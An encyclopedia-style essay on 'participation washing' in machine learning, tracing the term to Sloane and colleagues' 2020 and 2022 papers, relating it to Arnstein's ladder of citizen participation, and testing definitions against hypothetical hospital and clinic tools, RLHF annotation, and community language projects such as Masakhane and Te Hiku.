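# Participation washing in machine learning

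## What participation washing means and where the warning came from

Participation washing means claiming that the people a system affects helped to shape it, when they had little or no power over it. The charge has become common in debates about machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A bank may use such a program to score loan applicants, and a hospital may use one to identify patients who are getting worse. By 2020, researchers had gathered much evidence that these systems disproportionately harm groups that were already badly off, and some proposed involving affected people in the design work, a remedy that can fail if it becomes participation washing.

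### The 2020 paper and its later versions

In July 2020 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held a workshop called "Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning". In their call, the organisers spoke of building more democratic, cooperative and participatory systems. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) was a warning in response, written by Mona Sloane, a sociologist at New York University; Emanuel Moss, of the research institute Data & Society and the City University of New York; Olaitan Awomolo, of Temple University; and Laura Forlano, of the Illinois Institute of Technology. They thought the workshop's goal honourable but worried that people can take part in machine learning as unnoticed workers or short-term consultants without gaining any control over it, and that companies hoping to sell one product everywhere have little reason to offer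 more.

Sloane made the argument to a wider audience that August in MIT Technology Review, with *Participation-washing could be the next dangerous fad in machine learning* (2020), which ETV Bharat republished. The article is more favorable to the workshop than its headline suggests. Sloane described asking nurses and doctors to help develop a tool for detecting sepsis as the kind of intervention the field badly needed. But she feared that participation, like AI ethics, would become a fad "used to legitimize injustice".

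Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) followed with a longer version, *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, in October 2022 at EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms. They added material on how companies recruit people to supply data, and extended their doubts about corporate products to the public sector. They also used stronger language, calling participation "necessarily extractive" at the level of machine learning design, development and deployment. The warning about participation washing stayed almost word for word the same.

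Both versions introduce the danger by pointing to four other fields where they say it already existed. In international development, according to both, the participation of local communities rests on manufactured consent and on colonial or post-colonial structures of power. Companies invite "users" to co-creation sessions to generate product ideas. Philanthropic foundations challenge "the public" to help define so-called wicked problems, meaning problems with no agreed statement or solution. In urban design and architecture, procedures for engaging stakeholders (anyone who uses, works on or is affected by a project) often legitimise unjust plans and discount what users need. Both versions name a harm in development and urban design, but for companies and foundations they mostly imply criticism by putting "users" and "the public" in quotation marks. They cite other scholars here and document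 no case of their own, so the passage is better read as a prediction about machine learning than as evidence that participation washing had already happened there.

Sloane and her co-authors do not claim to have coined the term. They put "participation-washing" in quotation marks and call the impulse behind it familiar-sounding. Similar compounds were already in use: Hao's *In 2020, let's stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something* (2019) appeared half a year before the workshop. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB, 2024) lists "citizenwashing", "democracywashing" and "civicwashing" as relatives of greenwashing, all names for some kind of reputation laundering. In city planning, an essay excerpted in Experientia's *Post-it note city* calls the disingenuous use of participatory maps and apps "mapwashing". It seems safest to credit Sloane and her co-authors with bringing the term into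 the machine learning debate, where later writers commonly cite them for it.

### Participation before machine learning

The complaint is much older than the term. Participatory design, the tradition that the ICML workshop drew on, began as a political project in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, when workers and researchers set out to shape the technologies employers were introducing. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, describe it as a search for workplace democracy, in which researchers helped unions learn about new technology and bargain over it. According to Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, participation in this tradition was explicitly intended to equalise power between designers and the people they designed for.

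*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) emphasizes the role of unions. In UTOPIA, one of the best-known Scandinavian projects, participation came with a legal agreement backed by a trade union. Workers could make trouble if management ignored them, and this power did not depend on management's goodwill. Much of this bargaining power disappeared when the methods spread, though workshops and prototypes survived better. Birhane and colleagues report that large American corporations adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 80s, chiefly to get better products faster and more cheaply. Sloane and colleagues add that designers have also used participatory methods where they expected the public to resist a product.

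The best-known account of what such participation is worth comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. Her 1969 paper, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight kinds of involvement by how much power citizens had over the outcome.

| Rung | Group | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
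| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Manage the programme themselves |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Hold most of the decision-making seats |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate and trade with officials |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Give opinions that officials may ignore |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Hear about plans, usually with no way to answer |
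| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Attend sessions meant to "cure" them |
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Lend their names to rubber-stamp committees |

Arnstein's central claim is that participation without a redistribution of power "maintains the status quo", because those in charge can say they considered all sides while only some benefit. She used the word "manipulation" for the distortion of participation into a public relations vehicle, which is close to what people now mean by participation washing.

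In one of her examples, officials in New Haven, Connecticut, drafted a proposal for Model Cities money without the residents. They then called a meeting of about 300 people, told them that the meeting was an example of participation in planning, and asked for a show of hands on each component, such as who was in favour of a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood.

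But Arnstein did not think asking people's opinions was always a sham. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of giving lessons, although the residents had no formal power to change the plan. Arnstein also warned that the ladder is a simplification, that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc.

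Later writers have applied the ladder to AI. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports on the ladder's tokenistic middle rungs when they come without enforceable rights of influence.

### One term, two complaints

Neither version of Sloane and her co-authors' paper formally defines participation washing. The term appears in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, and each time the reader has to work out its meaning from context. Others have defined it in different ways.

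At the same 2022 conference, Birhane and colleagues defined the term to cover efforts mischaracterised as participation, weakly executed efforts, and efforts that co-opt participants' voices for aims settled in advance. These failings are rather different, since a badly run workshop need not deceive anyone. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, stress that designers benefit at the participants' expense and manufacture consent for decisions they made undemocratically. Makovska, Fletcher and Stoyanovich (2025), in *ONION*, define participation washing as the superficial use of participatory design to meet legal or public relations requirements. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat it as another word for tokenism, which means inviting people without giving them real decision-making power or following up on what they say. Ajmani, Ali Abdelkadir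 and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, apply it more broadly, to stakeholder engagement that falls short of meaningful participation.

*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) adds labour to the concept. It describes a facade of inclusivity that hides the exploitation of cheap or free annotation work (labelling the examples from which a system learns) and denies communities any influence. Bondre similarly uses "participant washing" to mean presenting labour such as data labelling as community engagement.

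The term therefore covers two complaints, that someone fakes people's influence and that someone hides their labour. An organisation that fakes influence draws attention to the people who came to its workshops, while a company that hides labour would rather nobody thought about the people who labelled its images. Faked influence should be remedied by sharing some power or claiming less, and hidden labour by acknowledging the workers, asking for their consent and paying them. A worker could receive fair pay and full credit and still have no say over the system.

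The confusion goes back to the original paper, whose abstract warns of participation washing and of "exploitative and extractive forms of community involvement" in a single sentence. Sloane and her co-authors want readers to count unnoticed labour as participation, so that its unfairness becomes visible. Birhane and colleagues disagree, arguing that nobody should conflate participation with labour and that people participate only if they know they are participating. Makovska and colleagues come closest to keeping the two apart, by giving unknowing involvement its own name, "hidden participation".

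### A working definition

A narrower definition is more useful, and three conditions seem to be enough: affected people are involved in some way, they can change little that matters about the system, and someone uses their involvement to claim legitimacy for it.

Participation washing requires all three. If nobody took part, a claim of participation is a fabrication. If participants could have changed the important decisions by objecting, the claim is fair, even if they liked the system and left it alone. If nobody uses the involvement to win trust or approval, people may have wasted their time, but this is not participation washing. On this definition, hidden labour is a separate wrong, and becomes participation washing only when someone presents it as a say in the design, as in Bondre's example.

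The definition also marks the term off from its neighbours, though writers do not use any of them consistently.

Tokenism is asking people for their views while giving them no say in any decision. The term describes how power is distributed, so it applies even when nobody publicizes the consultation. A city council that hears residents, ignores them and never mentions the hearing again has engaged in tokenism but not participation washing. Mushkani and colleagues miss this difference when they equate the two.

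*Civic Technologies* (2020) describes pseudo-participation as giving people the impression that they can bring about change through a website or other designed object, when an agenda has already fixed what they can do with it. New Haven's show of hands is an offline example. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) also includes the purpose of legitimising in its definition, so its "pseudo-participation" means almost the same thing as participation washing. However, people still make a decision when they choose between two real alternatives and have been promised that the result will be binding, even if the options were fixed in advance.

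Ethics washing uses talk of ethics, such as published principles, as cover for carrying on as before, and a company can do it without involving any outsiders. Open Future's *Friction in AI Governance* extends "participation washing" to ethical principles that are only for show, but in that usage the word "participation" adds no meaning.

Participation washing is hardest to distinguish from honest consultation, in which an organisation asks for views, keeps the decision and tells everyone so. Arnstein would probably have objected even to this, since she thought consultation on its own was a sham that gives no assurance that anybody will take the views into account. That is a fair complaint about power, but when the organisation describes the arrangement accurately, the people it consulted can see how little they were given and object to it, and outsiders do not mistake their attendance for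 agreement.

### A hospital alert tool

To test the definition, suppose a hospital buys a machine learning tool that alerts staff when a patient may be deteriorating. The vendor has already chosen what the tool predicts and which records it learns from. Managers have set the alert threshold and decided that a nurse must respond to each alert within ten minutes. Twelve nurses then try the tool in two workshops. They say the alerts are hard to read and there are far too many of them. The vendor rewrites the alert text, but the threshold and the ten-minute rule stay the same.

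At first the hospital describes the tool as "tested with nurses", which is true and roughly conveys what happened. A year later, when other hospitals are interested, a brochure calls it "co-designed by nurses". Both descriptions refer to the same workshops, in which twelve people had a small effect, so the first two conditions hold equally for both and only the claim differs. "Co-designed" would lead a sceptical nurse at another hospital to believe that colleagues helped make the decisions that will govern her shift, when they changed only the wording. The brochure is therefore participation washing, though the earlier description, taken by itself, is not.

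The case also shows that two parts of the definition need to be more precise. "Tested with nurses" claims the legitimacy of a product somebody has tried out, so the third condition has to refer specifically to the legitimacy that comes from affected people having shaped the system. The participants should also set the standard for what counts as "little that matters". A vendor could truthfully list the new alert text as a change made at the nurses' request, but the nurses' main complaint was the number of alerts. "Co-designed" would be a defensible exaggeration if they had been able to move the threshold, and might understate their role if they had been able to stop the purchase.

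Even the accurate phrase can mislead when it is used to answer a different question. Suppose the nurses' union asks whether staff agreed to the ten-minute rule, and management replies that the tool was tested with nurses. The reply is true, but it suggests that staff agreed when nobody did. Pandey and Saxena describe the same practice in public agencies, which can truthfully say that they consulted a community and use the consultation as a disguise.

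### Does anyone have to intend it?

Some definitions of participation washing suggest that it is deliberate, because they describe participation used to meet a public relations requirement or to co-opt people's voices for aims settled in advance. Arnstein's lowest rung also involves intent, since officials put citizens on committees expressly to engineer their support.

Pandey and Saxena argue that the pattern does not depend on anyone's bad faith. After studying 22 documents from three American public-sector deployments, they concluded that the problem lies in how institutions record participation. An agency has to show that it engaged people, so it keeps what fits into attendance counts, coded feedback and compliance reports. A demand not to deploy the system at all tends to be left out because, unlike a suggestion about wording, it does not fit easily into these records. Sloane and her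 co-authors allow for something similar when they write that talk of "ethical AI" has served as a smokescreen "despite good intentions".

The person who wrote the hospital's brochure may never have attended a workshop. She may have had a sign-in sheet, a list of changes the nurses asked for and a sincere belief that this is what co-design means. The nurse who reads the brochure is misled just as much as if the writer had meant to deceive her. It therefore seems better to leave intent out of the definition and consider it when deciding whom to blame. The drawback is that "washing" sounds like an accusation of lying, and an official who meant well will hear it that way. Critics can still make the charge without knowing anyone's intent, by checking which decisions the participants were able to change and what the organisation later said about them.

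## Participation as work, as consultation and as justice

People take part in machine learning in such different ways that it is not always obvious which decisions they could have changed. Sloane and colleagues distinguish three forms of participation. In participation as work, people supply, label or correct the data a system learns from. In participation as consultation, designers occasionally ask people for their views but make the decisions themselves. In participation as justice, designers and affected people work together over a long period and share control. Sloane and colleagues explain the forms mostly through examples and give no test for telling them apart, which is a problem when a project fits more than one.

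### Participation as work

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs that underlies much of modern image recognition. Hundreds of thousands of people took the photographs, researchers copied them from the web, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled them. Birhane and colleagues put the number of workers at over 49,000, in 167 countries. Sloane and her co-authors consider the photographers, web designers and labellers to be participants in every application that anyone later builds on ImageNet.

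Many of the other people the paper counts are unpaid, and some don't know they are contributing. Google predicts traffic from the movements of drivers who use Google Maps. Visitors to a website may have to prove they are human by classifying photographs in a reCAPTCHA test, and their answers help train image recognition. Companies do pay content moderators and the people who type up photographed receipts for apps that claim to use AI, but keep them out of sight. The paper also includes the effort of living with a finished system, such as explaining its output to puzzled users or losing sleep over a medical device. None of these people has much power over the terms on which they contribute, let alone over the system.

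The recommendation for participation as work is to ask people for consent, let them opt out, and pay those who agree. A banner in Google Maps could tell drivers when their data trains a model, and websites could offer an alternative to reCAPTCHA. Companies could also support their moderators properly and stop penalising users who refuse to leave reviews.

A case that Sloane and colleagues added to their paper in 2022 shows how little this may achieve. Critics had complained that face datasets contained too few people from minority groups, which made the resulting systems less accurate for them. Google then sent contractors into the streets to collect "selfies" from members of these groups, offering small rewards to those who signed a consent form. Sloane and colleagues object even though people consented and were paid, because people in such schemes often get partial or deceptive information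 and are in no position to turn the money down. Better information would solve part of this problem, but higher pay might not, since a larger sum is harder for a poor person to refuse. They nevertheless left their 2020 recommendation almost unchanged. Even if Google had followed it perfectly, the people photographed would have had no say in what the company did with the pictures.

### Participation as consultation

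The twelve nurses who tried the hospital's alert tool took part through consultation. Designers consult people in short, occasional projects such as workshops, hackathons, design sprints (a few days of concentrated work on a prototype) or websites that collect ideas. Participants can say what they like, but the designers decide what to do about it. Sloane and colleagues give examples from architecture, city planning, foundations and corporations, but none from machine learning.

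"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" describes three weaknesses of participation as consultation. First, organisers often find a lasting partnership too expensive, or avoid one to protect their intellectual property, so they design for a group without committing to include it over the long term. This can build existing inequalities into the procedure. Second, experts often do not know how to run a good consultation or whom to invite. Third, where a city requires a workshop before it will approve a building project, the workshop can become a performance that changes nothing.

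"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" recommends designing each consultation for its own setting, so that it gathers the right information from the right people, and documenting it so that others can learn from it. This should help a well-meaning organiser who invites the wrong people. It would do little about a property developer who only wants the permit, because he can adapt a workshop carefully to the neighbourhood and then ignore the results. The paper also recommends giving marginalised stakeholders space to co-design and co-produce systems. That might stop the developer, but it goes beyond consultation.

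### Participation as justice

The third form, participation as justice, consists of long-term partnerships in which designers and affected people stay in frequent contact. Sloane and her co-authors call this "designing with" people, and call both work and consultation "designing for" them. They do not specify which decisions the partners should control.

Participation as justice draws on several traditions. In participatory action research, people study their own situation together with researchers in order to gain more control over it. "Infrastructuring" means building up a community's capacity to keep designing after a project ends. Design justice puts marginalised groups at the centre of the design process, and data feminism applies feminist ideas about power to data. Crip technoscience treats disabled people as expert designers of everyday life and rejects the demand to eliminate disability.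 The category also includes activism, such as that of the Atlantic Towers tenants in Brooklyn, who defeated their landlord's plan to install facial recognition. This example fits the definition badly, because the tenants were not in partnership with anyone designing the system and got what they wanted by stopping it.

The authors recommend that such partnerships be genuine and long term, with open processes and real sharing of knowledge. They warn that using the language of design justice without the practice can only lead to co-optation, in which a company uses people's participation for its own ends. They write that design justice in a corporate setting "can almost be seen as an oxymoron", and that it appears impossible to design machine learning products that are genuinely just. If they are right, perhaps companies should not use the word "justice" for this work, and the third recommendation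 has little else to offer the companies that build most of these systems.

The two versions of the paper explain the purpose of these partnerships differently. In 2020, Sloane and colleagues wrote that trust requires ongoing relationships based on mutual benefit, reciprocity, equity and justice. They dropped that sentence in 2022 and wrote instead that designers seek partnerships to address the structural causes of harm, for example by creating ways for people to obtain recourse. The newer account is easier to check, since an outsider can find out whether people harmed by a system can appeal, but can hardly measure reciprocity. However, it no longer says that the partners should benefit from the work, and a community could have an excellent appeals process without receiving any of the money a product makes.

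### Can people participate without knowing it?

The most disputed step in the typology is counting the driver using Google Maps as a participant. In 2022 Sloane and colleagues argued that machine learning brings developers about as close to their subjects as participatory researchers are to theirs, because it depends on detailed and intimate data about people. They also argued that calling the relationship participation draws attention to the unequal power in it and helps to identify what developers owe people as a result.

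Birhane and colleagues count only knowing involvement as participation, because they think participation requires agency and intention. They note that critics have linked passive participation, in which a company harvests data from people who are just using social media, to surveillance and privacy violations. They also distinguish participation from consultation, inclusion and labour, but they argue only for the distinction from inclusion, because a person can belong to a group and never vote, write or act. Applied strictly, these distinctions would exclude two of the three forms, work and consultation. Birhane and colleagues do not always apply them, since they describe the labelling of ImageNet as an adoption of "non-expert participation".

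They seem to have the better case on the knowledge requirement. A company that uses a driver's movements without telling her owes her an explanation whether or not she is called a participant, and arguably owes her more because she never agreed. "Participation" also sounds voluntary, so a company could use the word to make data collection look like community involvement, which is the relabelling Bondre objects to. Under the broad usage, however, a company can't present the twelve people in a workshop as its only participants when it has also used the data of twelve million others.

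The broad usage has caught on to some extent. Data & Society (2023) lists experts labelling data among participatory methods, alongside citizens' juries and community organising. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, goes further in its *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement*, defining participation as any direct or indirect contribution to creating, developing, deploying or sustaining an AI system. Its first principle is that all participation is a form of labour that deserves recognition, and it cites Sloane and her co-authors for the requirements of consent, opt-out and pay. They wanted people to see hidden labour as participation, while Partnership on AI also wants organisers to treat workshop participation as labour. This could be useful because it gives workshop participants a claim to payment. Partnership on AI demands less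 on control. It tells developers to address imbalances of power, but accepts that most practitioners are unlikely to develop products jointly with communities and asks them to be "mindful" of when they are not gathering input.

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) offers a way to describe the driver's position without settling the dispute over whether she is "really" a participant. Ajmani and her co-authors adapt Arnstein's ladder into three rungs that people must climb in order. People must first have enough information to decide whether to take part, then be free to agree or refuse, and finally have agency, meaning the ability to shape the results of their participation. By this scheme, the driver has not reached the first rung.

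The paper's interviews with 12 people show why the rungs need separating. Fiona, a paid content moderator, had a contract but did not realise that her work was training an AI system. She had agreed to a job that might be "slightly challenging" and ended up watching gruesome videos of the war in her home country. Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, knew that AI companies were using her community's posts, but she could refuse only by leaving the community. Falen, a clinician who annotates therapy sessions for a mental health company, was informed and willing, and could turn down sessions she found too distressing. Her case is the happiest of the three, but being able to turn down sessions is a good working condition and does not obviously give her a say in what the company builds. The interviewees came from researchers' groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, so they probably knew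 more about AI than most contributors do.

### Two hard cases

Masakhane is a grassroots community of people working on language technology for African languages. Birhane and colleagues describe a Masakhane translation project with over 400 participants from more than 20 countries. Anyone could join, and people moved between contributing sentences, checking translations and building models. They voted on public meeting agendas and could object to or veto proposals. The project produced 46 translation benchmarks (standard tests of quality) from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English.

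The participants did the same kind of labour as ImageNet's workers, but they ran the project, so it seems to belong under justice. Birhane and her co-authors worry, however, that companies with far more computing power could use the shared data and tools to build profitable products and become the accepted authorities on African languages. They do not name a company that had done this by 2022. If this happened, someone who translated sentences for a project she helped to govern would also have done unpaid work for a company she had never dealt with. Sloane and her co-authors classify the relationship between designers and participants while a system is being made, so their categories do not cover what happens to the results afterwards.

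The Te Hiku project, run by a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, deals with this risk by restricting access to its data. Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language, te reo Māori, over ten days in 2018. According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, Te Hiku already had 3,500 hours of audio from native speakers. The project withheld the data from companies, on the principle that Māori should build any technology that uses it and benefit most from it. Kukutai (2024) reports that Te Hiku has also written *Kaitiakitanga*, or stewardship, licences for its apps and for the programming interface behind them. Te Hiku still built a useful speech recogniser, which the Institute of Directors' *Future-proofing te reo with data science* reports is 92% accurate and outperforms similar attempts by major international technology companies.

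Refusal has limits, though, because a community that licenses the recordings it holds still has no control over speech that a company finds elsewhere. *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023) criticised a multilingual speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web.

Māori opinion is not unanimous, although Birhane and her co-authors write of what "the Māori" argue. Taiuru, who defined the term "digital colonisation" in 2015, disputes Te Hiku's use of it against the translation company Lionbridge. In Taiuru's view, only one of the definition's ten criteria could apply to Lionbridge, and the same criterion could apply to Te Hiku. A long-term partnership with a community therefore doesn't settle who speaks for it.

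The phrase "designing with" also only partly fits Masakhane and Te Hiku. It implies that designers and affected people are separate groups, and that the designers invite the others to take part. In both projects, speakers of the languages started the work themselves and did not need to ask anyone for a share of control.

### Several forms in one project

A project can combine all three forms. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên et al., 2026) describes how 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries helped build a dataset of news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The organisers drafted a list of good and bad reporting practices and discussed it with 50 people at an unpaid online workshop. The workshop was close to consultation, although participants got new categories added, such as using the passive voice to excuse a killer.

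Participants in two later workshops, one in Spanish and one in English, received $60 each, or $100 if they also led a group. They revised the categories again and discussed whether AI should have any role in this kind of reporting, a question designers seldom ask others. After that, 28 people labelled articles at home for a base payment of $40, plus $50 to $150 if they did more.

The organisers shared control of the categories with participants but set the pay themselves. They considered consulting participants about pay but decided against it, because budgets and administrative rules left so little room for influence that asking would only burden them. The same person could therefore be a partner in deciding what counts as victim-blaming and a pieceworker in how they were paid. The labels "work", "consultation" and "justice" seem to describe particular decisions more accurately than whole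 projects.

Gao and colleagues also question whether deeper involvement is always better. Reading about murdered women is distressing, and many people who attended the later workshops chose not to continue to the labelling. The organisers concluded that people should be able to choose how much they take on. That is hard to reconcile with treating long-term partnership as the ideal for everyone.

### People who train language models

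Developers commonly improve a language model by paying people, called annotators, to compare its answers. A second model learns to predict which answers the annotators prefer, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), appears to give annotators a great deal of influence, since their preferences shape what millions of users read.

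In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that developers may want annotators to play. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have authority to settle a question because they represent the public.

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is a clear example of extension. The researchers said they were aligning the model with their own preferences, and one criterion for choosing annotators was agreement with the researchers at least 75% of the time. This is participation as work, with hardly any consultation. In a project the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement. Coyne classes that as evidence, and it comes closer to consultation. Authority would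 require a random or representative group whose decisions the developers had agreed to follow. That would give outsiders real control, but a panel could have this power for a week without forming the lasting relationship that participation as justice requires.

Most paid annotation probably counts as participation as work. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which compares data workers in four countries, describes the work as extremely fragmented and, with few exceptions, paid by the piece. Peter and Devlin add that annotators under pressure to meet quality targets tend to give the answers they think the client wants, so hiring a more diverse workforce may do little to diversify the views that reach the model. These workers usually know they are contributing, which meets Birhane and her co-authors' knowledge requirement, but that does not give them a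 say in the work.

A problem arises when a developer describes extension as one of the other roles. If a company selects annotators who agree with it and then presents their ratings as the public's judgment, it appears to have handed over some responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping nearly all the control. Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering". It is also participation washing by the definition used here if the annotators count as affected people and could not have changed the rules they applied.

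Developers can also have a language model compare the answers, which is much cheaper. In one version, people choose only the written principles that the model applies. The designers usually make that choice themselves, so hidden labour can fall without anyone outside the company gaining influence.

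## Why the authors say participation conflicts with scale

Sloane and colleagues recommend long-term partnerships but doubt that companies will pay for them. They give scale as the reason, using the word in two senses. In economics, it means revenue grows faster than costs as a business gets bigger. In the technology industry, "to scale" means to spread a product far beyond the setting where its makers developed it. Machine learning offers the prospect of both, because a program that has learned a pattern from one set of data can apply it elsewhere without being rebuilt.

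### The argument step by step

The argument takes up only a few paragraphs, and the authors do not number its steps. It seems to need five premises:

1. Commercial machine learning earns its return by spreading to new settings without a proportional rise in costs.
2. What participants contribute depends on the setting in which they gave it.
3. As the product spreads, their early influence is therefore diluted, unless the company repeats the participation.
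4. Repeating it costs money that companies do not plan to spend at that stage.
5. Users in the new settings still supply data and put up with errors, so their unpaid work fills the gap.

By this reasoning, a company hoping to sell one product everywhere has reason to consult people early and then stop, while still benefiting from users' work. In 2020, Sloane and colleagues presented the conflict as a matter of money, writing that a product could spread and still involve real partnerships if somebody budgeted for them.

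The five premises do not support the 2022 claim that participation in machine learning is "necessarily extractive", because premise 4 is about companies' plans, which can change. Sloane and colleagues also kept their advice about budgets and still call Indigenous control of data a promising development, which would be odd if extraction were unavoidable. The claim is easier to defend if it means participation is extractive while a company follows the business model in premise 1.

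### One clinic and two hundred

Suppose a company builds a tool that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. It spends $50,000 consulting staff and patients at one clinic, then sells the tool to 200 clinics, including that one. The table compares this approach with some alternatives, using invented prices.

| What the company does | Total cost | Cost per clinic sold to | Clinics heard |
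|---|---|---|---|
| Consults the first clinic only | $50,000 | $250 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Consults one clinic of each of five kinds | $250,000 | $1,250 | 5 (2.5%) |
| Repeats the full consultation everywhere | $10 million | $50,000 | 200 (100%) |
| Pays ten people at every clinic $20 each to answer an online survey | $40,000 | $200 | 200 (100%) |

If each clinic pays $20,000 a year for the tool, the company takes in $4 million a year, and consulting every clinic in full would cost two and a half years of revenue. Skipping the consultations saves the company nearly all of that money but may leave the clinics with a cost of their own. If doctors at each clinic spend a total of two hours a week correcting notes, 50 weeks a year, that comes to 20,000 hours across all the clinics, or $2 million a year at $100 an hour.

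If a local consultation halved the corrections, each clinic would save $5,000 a year, so a $50,000 consultation would take ten years to pay for itself. Even then, the company would have paid for the consultation while the clinic got the savings.

However, the company can advertise the first consultation everywhere at almost no cost. "Designed with clinicians and patients" may fairly describe what happened at the first clinic. At the other 199, it suggests to patients that people in their position had a say, though none did.

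### How well the premises hold

Premise 1 describes much commercial software well, but companies do adapt products for customers who will pay. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes a start-up that sells local weather predictions. Farmers wanted predictions for the next 8 to 12 hours, while racing teams wanted minute-by-minute predictions for the next three hours. The start-up had to weigh the cost of maintaining several specialised models against the poorer fit of a general one. Patients are in a weaker position than racing teams because the clinic is the customer.

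The premise also describes a way of doing business that machine learning does not require. Masakhane and Te Hiku built useful language technology without trying to sell one product everywhere. But Meg Young, who studies the governance of technology, writes that governments also tend to centralise decisions and deploy a single system at scale. The argument therefore seems to apply to any organisation that uses one system in many settings without budgeting for their differences.

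Premise 2 is only partly true. Patients at most clinics would probably want to be able to stop the recording, and doctors would want to check a note before it enters the record. The accents and idioms that the tool has to understand vary much more from clinic to clinic. *Making Doula Coordination Breakdowns Visible* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with a platform designed with doulas, who support people through pregnancy and birth. Working conditions differ between agencies, and the authors do not know how one platform could suit them all without splitting into separate versions or erasing what makes each agency's practice distinct. Even if the first clinic was right about what everyone needs, nobody at the other clinics consented to let it decide for them.

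Premise 3 refers to "influence," but Sloane and colleagues write that the "initial utility" of participation is diluted. The first clinic's influence may even grow. If its patients win a button that stops the recording, patients at all 200 clinics get one, and if its doctors win a note format that suits only them, doctors at every clinic get that too. The problem is that the other clinics have no influence of their own.

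Premise 4 depends heavily on the kind of participation. In the example, the online survey reaches every clinic for less than the price of one workshop, and companies have tried collecting public input on a larger scale. But people who answer a survey can usually respond only to what the company thought of asking, so it gives them little control. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, compare two questions for a high-school teacher: whether it matters more for a language model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions, and what could go wrong with a particular AI tutor in the teacher's own classroom. The teacher knows far more about the second, but the answer is harder to reuse. Moats (2024), in *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, likewise calls for working with specific communities on concrete problems and for giving them a stake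 in the result, including ownership of data or models.

Premise 5 has good support. Marres, Winthereik and González Fuster argue in *Infrastructural Participation in Digital Societies* that government and society now depend on small actions that digital systems require of their users. However, "unpaid" is not always accurate. The doctors who correct notes receive a salary, so the clinic subsidises the company. The farmers get more accurate predictions in return for the data from weather stations in their fields, although the start-up owns both the stations and the data.

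### A shared layer between model and clinic

The argument from scale is especially pressing for foundation models such as GPT-4, which developers train on very broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. Suresh and colleagues reviewed attempts to involve outsiders in such models and concluded that these attempts face a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far communities can shape a model meant for almost every use.

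Suresh and colleagues argue that the companies controlling foundation models have little incentive to share decisions, because they often avoid liability for what others do with their products, and partnering with an advocacy group exposes them to public criticism. Foundation models are also meant to be universal, so participants have to reason about abstract uses far from what they know. Finally, some central body has to run a model's development, and Suresh and colleagues expect this to limit participation even if that body is a university, a government or an open-source group. Their argument goes further than that of Sloane and her co-authors, which rests mainly on the pursuit of profit.

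They propose adding a layer, the "subfloor", between the foundation model and its applications. In this layer, non-profits, unions or local governments would own adapted models, datasets, audits and rules for a single field, such as healthcare. The "surface" above it is a particular tool in a particular place, where local people would help decide whether to use the tool at all.

One of their three hypothetical cases is a note-taking tool similar to the one above. An organisation in a mostly Black community collects recordings of African American Language, and Black midwives help it identify errors to look for in maternity care. Another organisation, representing Asian American immigrants, contributes recordings of other accents and identifies risks in mental health care. Together they adapt a shared speech model and audit it for both sets of risks. Each clinic can then focus on local questions,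 or refuse the tool.

If ten such organisations spent $100,000 each, and each of the 200 clinics then needed only a $5,000 local consultation, the total would be $2 million, compared with $10 million for starting again at each clinic. Suresh and colleagues thus accept premise 2 but deny part of premise 3, because participation doesn't have to start from nothing in every new setting. Sharing the work also weakens premise 4 by making repetition cheaper.

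The layer could also give communities some power over the foundation model. In the authors' journalism case, a union of media workers pools its members' claims and demands payment from developers that train on their articles, which gives it much more leverage than one newspaper or writer would have.

The proposal does not settle who would fund the ten organisations. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out who is responsible when a fault passes from the foundation model through the subfloor to a clinic, or where one subfloor should end and another begin. A subfloor for the whole English language could centralise power again, and a powerful company could use any subfloor for participation washing. Governing datasets would also burden participants, who may not want to spend their time on it.

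### Participation as infrastructure

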